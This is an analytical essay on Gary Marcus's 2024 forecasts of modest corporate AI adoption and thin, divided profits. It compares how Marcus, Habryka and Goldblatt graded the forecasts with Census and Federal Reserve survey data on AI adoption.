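# Gary Marcus's 2024 forecast of modest corporate AI adoption and small, divided profits

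## What Marcus predicted, and why

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. ChatGPT, the best-known example, came out in November 2022, and by early 2024 investors had put billions of dollars into the companies that train such systems. Forecasters disagreed about how soon ordinary businesses would rely on the technology and who would make money from it, and Gary Marcus was among the more skeptical. He is a cognitive scientist and a professor emeritus at New York University (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). He also built a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber. He dates his public criticism of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, to a 2012 New Yorker piece.

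### The list and its date

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions on Twitter (by then renamed X) about how the year would go. In shortened form they ran:

1. Seven to ten models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.
2. No massive advance, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one.
3. Price wars.
4. Hardly any moat for anyone. A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or forcing down its prices.
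5. No robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce as fluently as true ones.
6. "Modest lasting corporate adoption".
7. "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways".

At the end of 2024, Marcus traced the list to a tweet of March 10, 2024, and to a series of newsletter essays from 2023 and 2024. He did so in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, the review where he judged the list essentially correct. *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* (2024) and *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (2025), both also by Marcus, give March as the month too. Other people often date the list earlier, to the turn of 2023/24.

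The index of his 2023 posts, Marcus (2023), in *Sitemap*, has several titles on the same theme, such as "How long does AI hype take to die?", but no list of predictions for 2024. No January 2024 post with the seven items has turned up either, though he may still have written one at New Year. The earlier date may come from his separate forecast that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, but the original of that forecast has not turned up.

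Marcus tweeted his list ten weeks into 2024, which somewhat affects how much credit it deserves. Two days earlier, Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, had counted four new models from four vendors, all released within four weeks, that scored near or above GPT-4. Before those four weeks, no model had matched GPT-4 for about eleven months. By April, Marcus's *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* put the number of models on a par with GPT-4 at about five to seven. So the first prediction on the list extended a trend that anyone following the field could already see, whereas in December it would have been a real guess. The delay helped the two business predictions much less, because the first weeks of 2024 gave little indication of adoption or profits for the whole year.

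### From similar models to thin profits

Before March 2024, Marcus had not made the case for his two business predictions in one place, so readers have to piece it together from essays that approach the subject in different ways.

The earliest of them, from August 2023, is mostly about customers. Marcus, in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, observed that rumor put the industry's revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars while company valuations assumed markets worth trillions. Revenue could grow a thousandfold, he allowed, but he called that very speculative. (A thousandfold growth from a few hundred million would still stop short of one trillion.)

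Marcus expected programmers to keep paying for generative AI, because the tools suit their work and they are trained to catch the errors. He expected the same of marketers who need a lot of copy. Students would keep using chatbots, but they have little money and would probably switch to free ones. He thought other customers might quickly become discouraged, and cited a lawyer whom a judge had rebuked for relying on ChatGPT's legal research. Unless someone could fix hallucinations, he thought, generative AI probably would not make a trillion dollars a year, and he saw no concrete reason to expect a fix soon.

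This argument doesn't fully support the later forecast. An industry can fall far short of a trillion dollars a year and still earn sums that few people would call modest. In the August essay, Marcus argues against the valuations and says little about competition between the companies that train the models ("model developers").

Marcus added competition to his argument that autumn, when OpenAI's employees were trying to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $90 billion. In *Top 5 reasons OpenAI is probably not worth 90 billion dollars*, he pointed out that a billion dollars of revenue is not a billion dollars of profit. Models are extremely expensive to train and fairly expensive to run, and he expected their successors to cost more to train and to run. Many other companies knew how to build large language models (LLMs), and some were giving theirs away. Big customers were also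 wary. JP Morgan and Apple had banned the tools internally, partly because they feared leaking data.

In a November 2023 essay on OpenAI's next valuation, $86 billion, Marcus added that Elon Musk's company had replicated much of OpenAI's work in a few months. He also wrote that many companies had spent money testing LLMs but few were using them in their regular work, a claim important to his adoption forecast. He concluded that most of OpenAI's income came from proofs of concept, small trials that companies run before deciding whether to rely on a technology, and that this income "could dry up."

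Most of these points appear together in Marcus's essay *Happy 1st Birthday, GPT-4*, from the same month as the tweet. He saw a tentative convergence at GPT-4's level and no huge moat for OpenAI. He expected price wars and considered profitability "in question" because big models cost so much. He wrote that getting LLMs into production was hard and that most work so far was preliminary, but granted that companies had made a lot of progress in finding applications and putting models into practice.

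Marcus argued that several developers would reach about the same level, so customers could switch between them without losing much. With no moat, each developer would have to match the others' price cuts. Costs would stay high, leaving little profit for the developers to share. Unreliable output would keep most companies from going beyond trials, so sales would be too few to make up for the low prices.

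By mid-March 2024, Marcus had stated the convergence, the lack of a moat, the price wars, the high costs and the difficulty of production use. He did not spell out how price wars would lead to thin profits until November, when he wrote in *CONFIRMED* that everyone was landing in about the same place, LLMs would become a commodity, price wars would hold revenue down, and with chips so expensive "profits will be elusive." The point about sales volume is an inference from his remarks on reliability. The split is also an inference. "7-10" appears in both the item on models and the item on profits, which suggests that he gave each developer of a GPT-4-level model a share, but he does not explain in any of these essays why all of them should earn a profit or why their shares should be similar in size.

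The weakest step in Marcus's argument is probably the inference that companies with similar models have no moat. A bank may stay with a supplier whose model is no better than its competitors' because the bank's lawyers have approved the contract, or because the model is built into software that its staff already use. Marcus briefly considered brand loyalty in his piece on the $90 billion valuation, but his example was students, who have less reason to stay with a supplier than almost any other customers.

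The argument also implies a worse outcome than modest profits. If the products really are interchangeable, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of answering one more request, which leaves nothing to pay for training, so the companies lose money. Marcus has since moved in this direction. He forecast that profits from AI models in 2025 would be "modest or nonexistent," and in a 2025 post he expected them to be meager or nil for most companies that build models.

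In the same post, Marcus expected LLMs to end up virtually free, and a low price normally encourages use. His adoption prediction therefore depends almost entirely on LLMs being unreliable, and it could fail even if his profit prediction held. His favorite comparison, between LLM companies and airlines, illustrates this. In a June 2026 Financial Times op-ed, which Ma reports, he said both have small margins, intense competition, high expenses and dependence on hardware from outside vendors. Airlines earn little for those reasons, even though businesses everywhere use them.

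### What the words leave open

Apart from "7-10", Marcus attached no number to either business item, and he defined none of the words.

"Modest lasting corporate adoption" can mean modest adoption that lasts, or adoption of which only a modest part lasts. Suppose fifteen out of a hundred companies put a chatbot to regular work in 2024 and all fifteen keep it. The forecast is then right on the first reading and wrong on the second. If sixty start and fifteen keep it, the forecast is wrong on the first reading and right on the second. A looser reading would count only the companies that keep the chatbot, fifteen in both cases, and ignore how many had tried it. If one has to choose, I think the looser reading is the most likely, because the November 2023 essay contrasts paying for tests with using LLMs in production.

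Marcus also didn't say how long adoption had to continue to count as "lasting". A company that adopted AI in October 2024 could not have shown by the end of the year whether it would keep using it, so nobody could fully judge this prediction then.

"Corporate adoption" might mean the share of companies that use AI, the share of their staff who use it, or the amount they spend on it. Marcus's examples are mostly large firms, and in his forecast for 2025 he distinguishes between companies that "experiment" and the wide use of production-grade systems. An office where people draft emails with ChatGPT would hardly count by that standard, but a survey of whether companies use AI would probably include it.

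Whether a forecast counts as "modest" depends on the comparison. In August 2023 Marcus judged the industry against its valuations, and in his review of 2024 he judged adoption against what most people had expected. Five billion dollars of profit would be small for a trillion-dollar market but enormous relative to 2023 revenue.

Marcus was clearer about "profits", since he had insisted that they are different from revenue, so fast-growing sales alone do not refute him. But he did not say whether he meant operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and one-off items) or net profit, which includes those items.

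The tweet also did not name the companies whose profits would be split. In his review, Marcus excluded hardware companies such as Nvidia, reasoning that they profit from chips rather than models. This fits the tweet's wording, since the seven to ten shares of profit seem to correspond to the seven to ten models. But he stated the exclusion only after the year had ended, and in his August 2023 essay he had named Nvidia among the companies whose stock might fall if generative AI disappointed. It remains unclear whether the forecast covers cloud companies that rent out computing power or firms that build products on other companies' models.

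It is hard to define what counts as a split. If one developer earned nine tenths of the profit and nine others shared the rest, the profit would be split ten ways, but that can hardly be what Marcus meant. There would also be no profit to split if the developers lost money overall.

### Other forecasts for 2024

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, made the forecast that contrasts most clearly with Marcus's. In Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in AI in 2024* (2023), published on December 8, he expected "mass adoption by companies" that would start to deliver some of the long-awaited gains in productivity. He thought the jobs of lawyers, creative workers and finance professors would change quite a bit within the year, though AI would rarely automate a whole job. His forecast is as vague as Marcus's, so both men could claim to have been right if many companies adopted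 AI in 2024 but few kept using it.

The forecast by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was closer to Marcus's and came two months earlier. In *Get Ready for the Great AI Disappointment*, a Wired op-ed of January 12, Acemoglu (2024) called generative AI impressive but expected it to fall short of the previous year's hype and thought its shortcomings would dominate the coming year.

Many people in the industry were also cautious. The Next Web's *After a year of breathless hype, AI will face reality in 2024* (2023) gathered the views of European technologists, who expected companies to adopt AI carefully and to ask for proof that it paid. The article cited research by Infosys, an Indian IT company, which found that only 6% of European companies were producing business value with generative AI. It also cited the consultancy Gartner, which placed the technology at a "peak of inflated expectations"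 with a "trough of disillusionment" to follow. Paraag Amin, the finance chief of a company that serves game studios, expected no real revenue from AI in games before 2025, partly because paid products had to compete with free ones.

Marcus thus disagreed with Brynjolfsson about adoption but agreed with many of the others, and he made his prediction about three months after most of these people had spoken. His profit prediction was bolder. Amin had made a rudimentary version of the same argument about one industry, but neither he nor Brynjolfsson nor Acemoglu predicted how many companies would share the profits.

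## How Marcus and his critics graded the forecast

### Marcus's review of 2024

Marcus published his review at New Year 2025. It mentions "yesterday's bet" with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They signed the bet on December 30, 2024, which suggests Marcus published the review on December 31, though in it he calls 2025 "this year."

Marcus wrote that all seven predictions were "pretty much right on the money". His one caveat was that o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December, might count as the massive advance he had ruled out. But OpenAI had not released it, and few outsiders had examined it.

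Marcus dealt with the two business predictions in a few sentences. He wrote that corporate adoption was "far more limited than most people expected." This compares adoption with expectations, whereas his tweet had predicted that it would be modest. If most people had expected 60% of companies to use generative AI and 40% did, adoption would have fallen well short of expectations, but few people would call it modest for a two-year-old product. The comparison also depends on whose expectations count. Almost any result would look limited next to the "mass adoption" that Brynjolfsson forecast, but Acemoglu, like Marcus, had expected a disappointing year. Marcus gave no figure, didn't say whose expectations he meant, and left out the word "lasting" from his original prediction.

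He wrote that total profits across all companies except hardware makers had been "modest at best" and that most of the companies had lost money. At least three had gone through deals that were effectively acquisitions, with relatively little profit for their investors. Adding "at best" means the forecast would also count as correct if the companies had lost money overall. That's a fair way to read a skeptic's forecast, but it is looser than the original wording.

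Marcus didn't say whether profits had split as he forecast, and his own evidence suggests they hadn't. If most of ten developers lost money, at most four made a profit, which is too few for a seven-way split. He may have had a larger group of companies in mind, but he didn't say so. The only other range in his list was the number of GPT-4-level models, which he didn't count either, writing only that there were now "many".

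Marcus was more self-critical about forecasts outside the seven. He called his prediction of a "year of AI disillusionment" overstated and asked for partial credit. He granted that many people were still enthusiastic, but cited a Wall Street Journal report that early customers of Microsoft's AI assistant wondered whether it was worth the money. He also acknowledged that events had not confirmed his 2023 suggestion that people might someday see OpenAI as the AI equivalent of WeWork, the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed.

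Marcus had been "flat out wrong" about investors. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, let alone one that valued it at over $150 billion. His mistake means that people with a lot of money at stake disagreed with him about where the business was heading. It does not refute his profit prediction, because investors pay for profits they expect years later.

### The bubble forecast of August 2024

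In August 2024, Marcus told his readers that he had just written an essay for Wired predicting that the AI bubble would collapse in 2025, and that he already regretted the date. He now thought the collapse was "days or weeks from now, not months." Further down, he wrote a little more cautiously that it was likely before the end of the year. He meant a financial collapse, in which investors might spend less and companies valued at billions might fold, but the technology itself would survive.

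No such collapse happened in 2024, and the review does not mention the forecast. It opens with the claim that the 2024 predictions in his newsletter had held up "by and large, with some caveats", but the caveat closest to this forecast is the one about investors and OpenAI's funding.

The collapse Marcus forecast in August did not happen by his deadline. That has no direct bearing on his adoption and profit predictions, because a company can lose money for years while investors cover the losses. It matters more to anyone who treats his score of seven out of seven as a measure of his judgment about the AI business, since the deadline made the August forecast easier to check than either business prediction on the list.

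In the same August post, Marcus cited the March predictions as one of his credentials and wrote that all of them had held firm. More than four months of the year remained, so it was too early to grade the year's profits, let alone whether adoption would last.

Marcus has continued to argue that AI is a bubble, but with less precise dates for its collapse. In December 2025, he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year the bubble peaked, though he added that valuations might rise before they fell. On November 5, 2026, during a sharp fall in the markets, he wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped." If it has, the collapse came about 27 months after he said it was days or weeks away.

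### Habryka's score

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI. He graded the seven predictions there at Marcus's request. The participants discuss o3 as available and GPT-5 as still to come, which dates the exchange to between April and August 2025.

For each prediction, Habryka wrote an inverse and asked which of the two looked more correct in retrospect. This helps with forecasts as vague as these, because "modest profits" sounds right about almost any year unless the grader has to say what would have made it wrong.

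| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance | A massive advance in the leading models | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies don't have to cut prices often to stay competitive | 1 |
| Very little moat | Leading companies can earn large sums without worrying much about competitors | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | None given | 1 |
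| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Adoption very close to zero, or among the fastest of any technology in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high returns, with very few or very many companies earning most of the profit | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **3.25 of 7** |

Habryka gave numerical scores to only three of the items (0.35, 0.8 and 0.1). He called the others true or false, and his total implies that he counted true as 1 and false as 0. He thought a total of four would also be defensible but five would be a serious stretch.

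Marcus lost 3.75 points on this count, including 1.9 on the two business predictions. He scored 3.15 out of 5, or 63%, on the other five. Most of the remaining loss came from "no massive advance". Habryka marked that prediction false because 2024 brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The method works badly for adoption because one half of the inverse, "very close to zero," describes a level, while the other, "among the fastest in US history," describes a speed. If the share of companies using a technology rises from 3% to 9% within a year, the technology is spreading very fast but is still rare. Marcus's prediction and its inverse would both be true, so comparing them wouldn't show which was right. The inverse can also be too generous to Marcus. If 40% of companies had taken up generative AI at an ordinary pace, neither half would apply, and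 Marcus would be graded correct even though hardly anyone would call that level of adoption modest. "Widespread lasting adoption" would have been a better inverse, though a grader would have to decide how many companies count as widespread.

Habryka's evidence has a similar weakness. He wrote that every corporation in the world was trying to adopt AI into its products, even in slow-moving industries, and that he could not think of a technology that would falsify the prediction if this did not. But Marcus's forecast was about lasting adoption, and companies that are trying to adopt AI may later abandon it.

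Habryka graded the profit prediction against the whole industry, including chip makers. He pointed out that Nvidia was making more profit than it cost to operate OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By that measure, profits were enormous and the prediction is plainly false. He still gave it 0.1 because the leading developers were spending more than they made.

Habryka's argument did not really depend on Nvidia, however. His inverse includes very low returns, so if the developers as a group lost money, it still fits better than "modest profits", and Marcus's forecast would be too high. Habryka also argued that profits were too concentrated for a seven-way split, since he could see only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers, plus Nvidia. But he also said that the leading developers were spending more than they made, which would leave them no profits to split, so his point makes more sense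 about revenue.

### Marcus's reply and the commenters

Marcus called the critique uncharitable and "redolent of motivated reasoning". He was most annoyed at getting no credit for his GPT-5 prediction, since he said practically everybody had thought the model was imminent. He conceded that his forecast of seven to ten models was too low, but said there were only about two when he made it. That figure makes the forecast look bolder than it was, because Willison had counted four new ones two days before the tweet.

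On adoption, Marcus answered that many corporations had tried AI, "but proofs of concept are not adoption", and cited articles and surveys about companies that had not got the return they expected. On profits, he accused Habryka of inventing his own definition.

His point about proofs of concept is a good one. He had already contrasted tests with regular use in November 2023, so he did not invent the distinction to defend the forecast. The appeal to disappointing returns is weaker. One commenter objected that Marcus had predicted modest lasting adoption, which is not the same as a poor return on investment. A company may keep a tool for years even though it saves less money than hoped.

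The same commenter agreed with Marcus on profits and thought Marcus had clearly not meant to count the money made by "the people selling the shovels". The tweet didn't mention this exclusion, so Habryka could reasonably complain, but Marcus had stated it in his review months before Habryka wrote.

Commenters disagreed about adoption. One, robo, judged the prediction true because many corporations in California were trying to make AI useful, fewer were doing so elsewhere, and it was unclear whether the efforts would last. Another argued that the difference between trying and succeeding matters especially for general-purpose AI, since part of its appeal is that a company shouldn't have to reorganize its work around it. A third disagreed with them and cited surveys that showed rapid growth, including one in which the average number of uses in production doubled between October 2023 and December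 2024. This again measures the speed of adoption rather than its extent, but the survey did at least count production use and not trials.

Habryka conceded a little over the word "lasting". He thought Marcus had a better case, though still a weak one, if Marcus meant that only the lasting part would be modest. He also thought nobody could settle that for another year or two. If one plausible reading was still open, the item should probably have had no score yet, rather than a zero.

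One commenter proposed a test that requires less waiting, using warehouse robots as the example. A company might try a robot system on a small scale in the first quarter, extend it to most of the warehouse over the next two, then start on a second warehouse in the fourth and announce plans for many more. The commenter thought it reasonable to call that lasting adoption, but not if the company was still running its small trial in the fourth quarter. Habryka agreed with the idea but knew of no data for applying it to AI.

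### Forecasts with numbers

Another commenter advised Marcus to write predictions precise enough to hold up under an uncharitable reading, if necessary in a post linked from the tweet. As an example, he rewrote "no massive advance" to say that no system released in 2024 would, through scaled-up training, improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Marcus would have been fairly clearly right under that wording. Someone else noted that "7+" models would have been correct, while "7–10" was wrong. This commenter also thought that Marcus and Habryka knew different people. Many in Habryka's circle had expected dozens of GPT-4-level models since mid-2023, based on estimates of how many chips Nvidia would make, so they found Marcus's range timid even though he considered it bold.

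The business predictions also needed numerical limits. Marcus could have written, for example, that fewer than a fifth of large American companies would be using generative AI in production at the end of 2024 and still be using it a year later. He could also have set a maximum for the developers' combined operating profit and for the share that any one of them would earn.

Marcus could write forecasts with clear terms for grading. In the bet signed just before the review, he and Brundage listed ten tasks and agreed that a panel of judges would decide whether AI could perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. The review also recommended forecasting questions about AI benchmarks and revenues in 2025.

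Planned Obsolescence's writer answered a survey of that kind for her newsletter's field in December 2024, and the results showed that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI revenue. Marcus's list can't be checked that way. The creator of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a Manifold prediction market on his longer-term forecasts, called Marcus's grading of the 2024 list "somewhat debatable". The creator planned to go by general consensus instead, and chose not to bet because that standard was so loosely defined.

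### The renewed predictions for 2025

In the review, Marcus also made 25 predictions for 2025, this time sorted by confidence. He had high confidence that profits from AI models would stay "modest or nonexistent". He had only medium confidence that companies would keep experimenting while adoption of production-grade systems remained "tentative". He also had medium confidence that o3's price and doubts about its robustness would keep most companies from using it widely.

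The new profit prediction is better than the old one because Marcus excluded chip makers in advance and losses now clearly count in his favor. He also dropped the seven-to-ten-way split, without explaining why. The adoption prediction now separates trials from production use. But neither prediction includes a number, and "tentative" is no easier to measure than "modest".

A year later, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct, but he did not name the one that failed. The count excludes the adoption prediction because he had given it medium confidence. He presumably counted the profit prediction as a success, since he wrote that few AI companies apart from Nvidia were making a profit. Grading it that way again changes the test, from the amount of profit to the number of profitable companies. If one developer earned $20 billion and all the others lost a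 little, few companies would be profitable, but total profits would not be modest.

Many of the seventeen predictions were also quite safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue, that AI would replace few if any radiologists, and that hallucinations would persist. Getting sixteen right is therefore little evidence of how well Marcus judges the AI business. His short list for 2026 contains a prediction about valuations but none about adoption or profits.

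### Goldblatt's dataset

In March 2026, David Goldblatt published a dataset of 2,218 testable claims in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. The claims came from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT each analyzed the posts, and Goldblatt reconciled the results. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked, and did best when he criticized specific technical faults.

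Marcus's economic claims fared worse. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Goldblatt reported that the evidence contradicted 41% of the 63 claims about a bubble. It supported 57% of the 120 claims about hallucinations. He gave no separate figures there for adoption or profits, so his figure for the bubble claims is the closest thing to a grade for Marcus's business forecasts.

These percentages are not very reliable, because no human checked the verdicts. The main scores came from Claude, whose reasons and sources for each claim are not in the dataset. One reader noticed that many of the "supported" claims were banal, such as the remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Goldblatt accepted much of the criticism and described the dataset as closer to a first draft than a final verdict. The grading reflects the evidence as of March 2, 2026, eight months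 before the market fall that Marcus took as a sign that the bubble had popped, so some verdicts on the bubble might be different now.

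## Was corporate adoption modest, and did it last?

### How many companies used AI in 2024

The US Census Bureau has asked American companies about AI every two weeks since September 2023, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, calls the survey the best source for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI. The bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million private employers outside farming and contacts about 200,000 of them in each round. About 16% replied in the first months of the AI questions. The bureau weights the replies to match the national mix of companies by state, sector and size. The results will still be somewhat off if companies that don't reply use AI more or less than those that do.

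For the first two years, the bureau asked whether, in the previous two weeks, the business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Its examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, reported that 3.7% of companies said yes in September 2023 and 5.4% at the end of February 2024, days before Marcus's tweet. By sector, the share ranged from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18.1% in the information sector. According to Allen, the overall share rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it was about 5.7% in September 2024.

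That is a low number, partly because of how the question was worded. In November 2025 the bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". In an article for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Nathan Goldschlag reports 10% under the old wording that September and 17.3% under the new one in November. The jump came largely from the new wording, because the old question missed companies that used AI only for marketing or accounts. Marketing copy was one of the few uses that Marcus had expected people to keep paying for. If the old wording missed the same proportion in 2024, about 10% of companies would have said yes to the broader question in September 2024. This estimate is rough, because the jump differed a lot between sectors.

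European statistics suggest a higher figure. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks companies with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that about 4% of EU companies use AI for production and about five times as many use it for any purpose. Applying the same relationship to American companies, the bank's economists estimated that 34% were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. But when the Census Bureau broadened its own question later that year, it found half that share. The economists think a list of specific technologies may catch uses that a single general question misses. Even so, the 34% estimate is probably too high to use for 2024.

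Other surveys gave much higher figures. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, found that adoption rates in surveys of firms ranged from 5% to about 40%, and some were higher.

| Population | What counts as use | Share in 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies, September | AI in producing goods or services | about 5.7% | Derived from Allen |
| US companies with 250 or more employees, August | AI in producing goods or services | 7.8% | Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) |
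| US workers, August | Generative AI for work | 33% | Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) |
| Small businesses in a Federal Reserve credit survey | Using AI or planning to | nearly 40% | San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026) |
| Organizations in Stanford's AI Index | Organizational adoption of AI | 78% | Business Data Solutions' *Enterprise AI Adoption* |

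Company size explains much of the spread. Allen notes that 95% of American companies have fewer than 50 employees, but these companies employ only about 27% of workers. Companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56%. Large companies use AI more, so weighting companies by number of employees gives a higher adoption rate than counting each company once. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found in Census data that 18% of companies used AI in the winter of 2025/26, and that these companies employed 32% of workers.

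That is still far below the 78% in the Atlanta Fed's November 2025 survey of executives, which was also weighted by employment. John Haltiwanger, an economist who works on the Census survey, explained most of the remaining gap in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). The executive surveys include many larger companies from industries that use AI heavily. When he and his colleagues gave such companies more weight in the Census data, they got adoption rates of 50% to 70%.

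In 2024, however, only 7.8% of large companies told the Census Bureau that they used AI in production, so company size alone could not have produced a figure like 78%. The definition of use must have mattered more. McKinsey, a consultancy, defines it loosely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes McKinsey's latest survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function. A company of 50,000 people can meet that definition if one team uses AI regularly, and more than a third of the respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

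Survey results also depend on who answers. The person who fills in the Census form may work in accounting and know little about the company's software. In late 2025, about a tenth of respondents said they did not know whether their company used AI. Executives should know more, but Allen suggests that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

Most of these surveys also count every kind of AI, whereas Marcus was writing about generative AI. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the share falls from 78% to 54% when only large language models count. The Census survey would also count a bank that has used machine learning to detect fraud since 2015, so its total includes some companies that Marcus's forecast doesn't cover.

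None of these measures quite matches what he meant by adoption, which was production use, not trials. The original Census question comes closest because the bureau designed it to capture significant use, but it could miss a chatbot that answers thousands of customers a day, which is clearly production use. Under the broader question, the rate among large companies rose from about 12% to about 30% within half a year, though some of that was real growth. Scaling up the 2024 figure by the same factor gives about a fifth of large companies, compared with a tenth of all companies. Most people would call both figures modest for a technology that so many executives were talking about.

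Marcus's forecast of modest adoption held up better than his explanation for it. He expected unreliable output to hold companies back, but in early 2024 non-users most often said that AI did not apply to their business. That was still the most common reason two years later, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026). Roughly 20% of businesses with no plans to use AI had safety concerns, and a similar share knew too little about what it can do. Some managers may say "not applicable" when they mean "not good enough for us", but a roofing company with six employees may have little use for a language model.

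### How fast the number grew

Crane and colleagues also calculated annualized growth rates, which convert the growth over some period into the growth over a full year at the same pace. The rates were 78.4% in the Census survey, 73% in a US Chamber of Commerce survey, and 38% in an American Bar Association survey of lawyers. Crane and colleagues concluded that adoption was rising very fast, however one measured its level.

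The Census figures for 2024 can support both Marcus and Habryka. The share of companies that reported using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of the year to about 7% in the first quarter of 2025. That is an increase of 2.4 percentage points, or about half, which is fast for any business technology. The share would pass 50% in about five years if it kept growing by half each year, but would take about eighteen if it kept gaining 2.4 points a year. Marcus's word "modest" describes an amount, so the level of adoption is a fairer test of his forecast than the growth rate.

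The growth was also uneven. In early 2024, companies' plans implied that adoption would rise from 5.4% at the end of February to about 6.6% by early fall, but it had reached only about 5.7% in September. Workers' use of generative AI also seems to have stalled. It was 33% in August 2024, and Allen's figures imply about 31% that November, a drop that may be due to chance. Goldschlag found that companies' use of AI began to rise faster at the start of 2025. Adoption barely changed for most of the period between Marcus's tweet and his review, which was a better result for him than the annual growth rates suggest.

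Comparisons with older technologies usually concern people, not companies. CFO Dive reported early results from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Less than two years after generative AI's debut, 28% of workers were using it on the job, 24% at least once a week and about 11% every day. The Federal Reserve's later series puts the August 2024 figure higher, at 33%. People are taking up generative AI as rapidly as they took up personal computers in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*. According to the 2026 AI Index, generative AI was adopted by 53% of the population within three years, faster than the computer or the internet.

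These comparisons support part of Habryka's claim about record speed, but they are weak evidence about companies. A worker can quickly open a free chatbot account, whereas a company that wants to build a language model into its claims department has to choose a supplier, get legal approval, connect the model to its records and decide who checks the output. Goldschlag cites two earlier technologies that companies had to install. Electricity rose from 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53% in 1929, and 12% of American manufacturing plants were using industrial robots sixty years after the first one. By that standard, going from 4.6% to 10% in twenty months is remarkably quick, though Goldschlag also accurately calls AI's spread in many sectors "quite low".

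### Whether the use lasted

Habryka thought it would take another year or two to see whether the adoption of 2024 had lasted. That time has passed, but the official figures don't show whether it did, because the Census Bureau draws a new sample every year and doesn't follow companies from 2024 into 2026. It publishes the share of companies that use AI at a given time. If that share rose from 6% in late 2024 to 10% a year later, for example, the original users might all have continued, or they might all have stopped while other companies started.

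Companies' plans offer a little indirect evidence. Goldschlag compared the share of companies using AI with the share that, six months earlier, had expected to use it. The two shares are close, apart from the shortfall in 2024, and Garcia Luna infers that companies are probably following through on their plans. But the companies that planned to use AI may not be the same ones that later did, and a company that carried out its plan may have stopped using AI a few months later.

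There was one apparent reversal. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures in which AI use among the largest companies had started to fall. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes a version in which the rate peaked at around 14% in July 2025 and fell to about 12% by August. Some of the drop may have been chance, since companies of this size send in only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 replies in each round. The survey's wording changed two months later, so the old series can't be followed any further. Under the new wording, the rate for large companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October, so any decline was brief.

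The looser reading of "modest lasting adoption" counts only the companies that kept using AI. The missing data matters less on this reading, because those companies cannot outnumber the ones that used AI in 2024. If about a tenth of American companies used it then, lasting adoption was at most a tenth, and Marcus was right however many of them kept using it.

The AI Index reported that 78% of organizations used AI in 2024, and its next edition put the figure at 88%. If both figures describe the same set of organizations, at least 66% used AI both times, because only 12% were non-users at the later date. At least roughly 85% of the 2024 users were therefore still using AI. The two sets of organizations probably differ, and the calculation doesn't show whether any of them kept the same tool. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a reading of Marcus's forecast in which most companies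 tried AI and only a few kept using it.

Marcus argued in his reply to Habryka that companies had not got the returns they expected. Surveys of executives largely support this. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

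Two other surveys had slightly better results. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on operating earnings. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found productivity gains that varied by sector. These results may be consistent with those of Yotzov and colleagues, because large gains at a few companies can raise the average while most companies notice none. All these results are executives' own estimates, and few executives can know what their company would have earned without AI.

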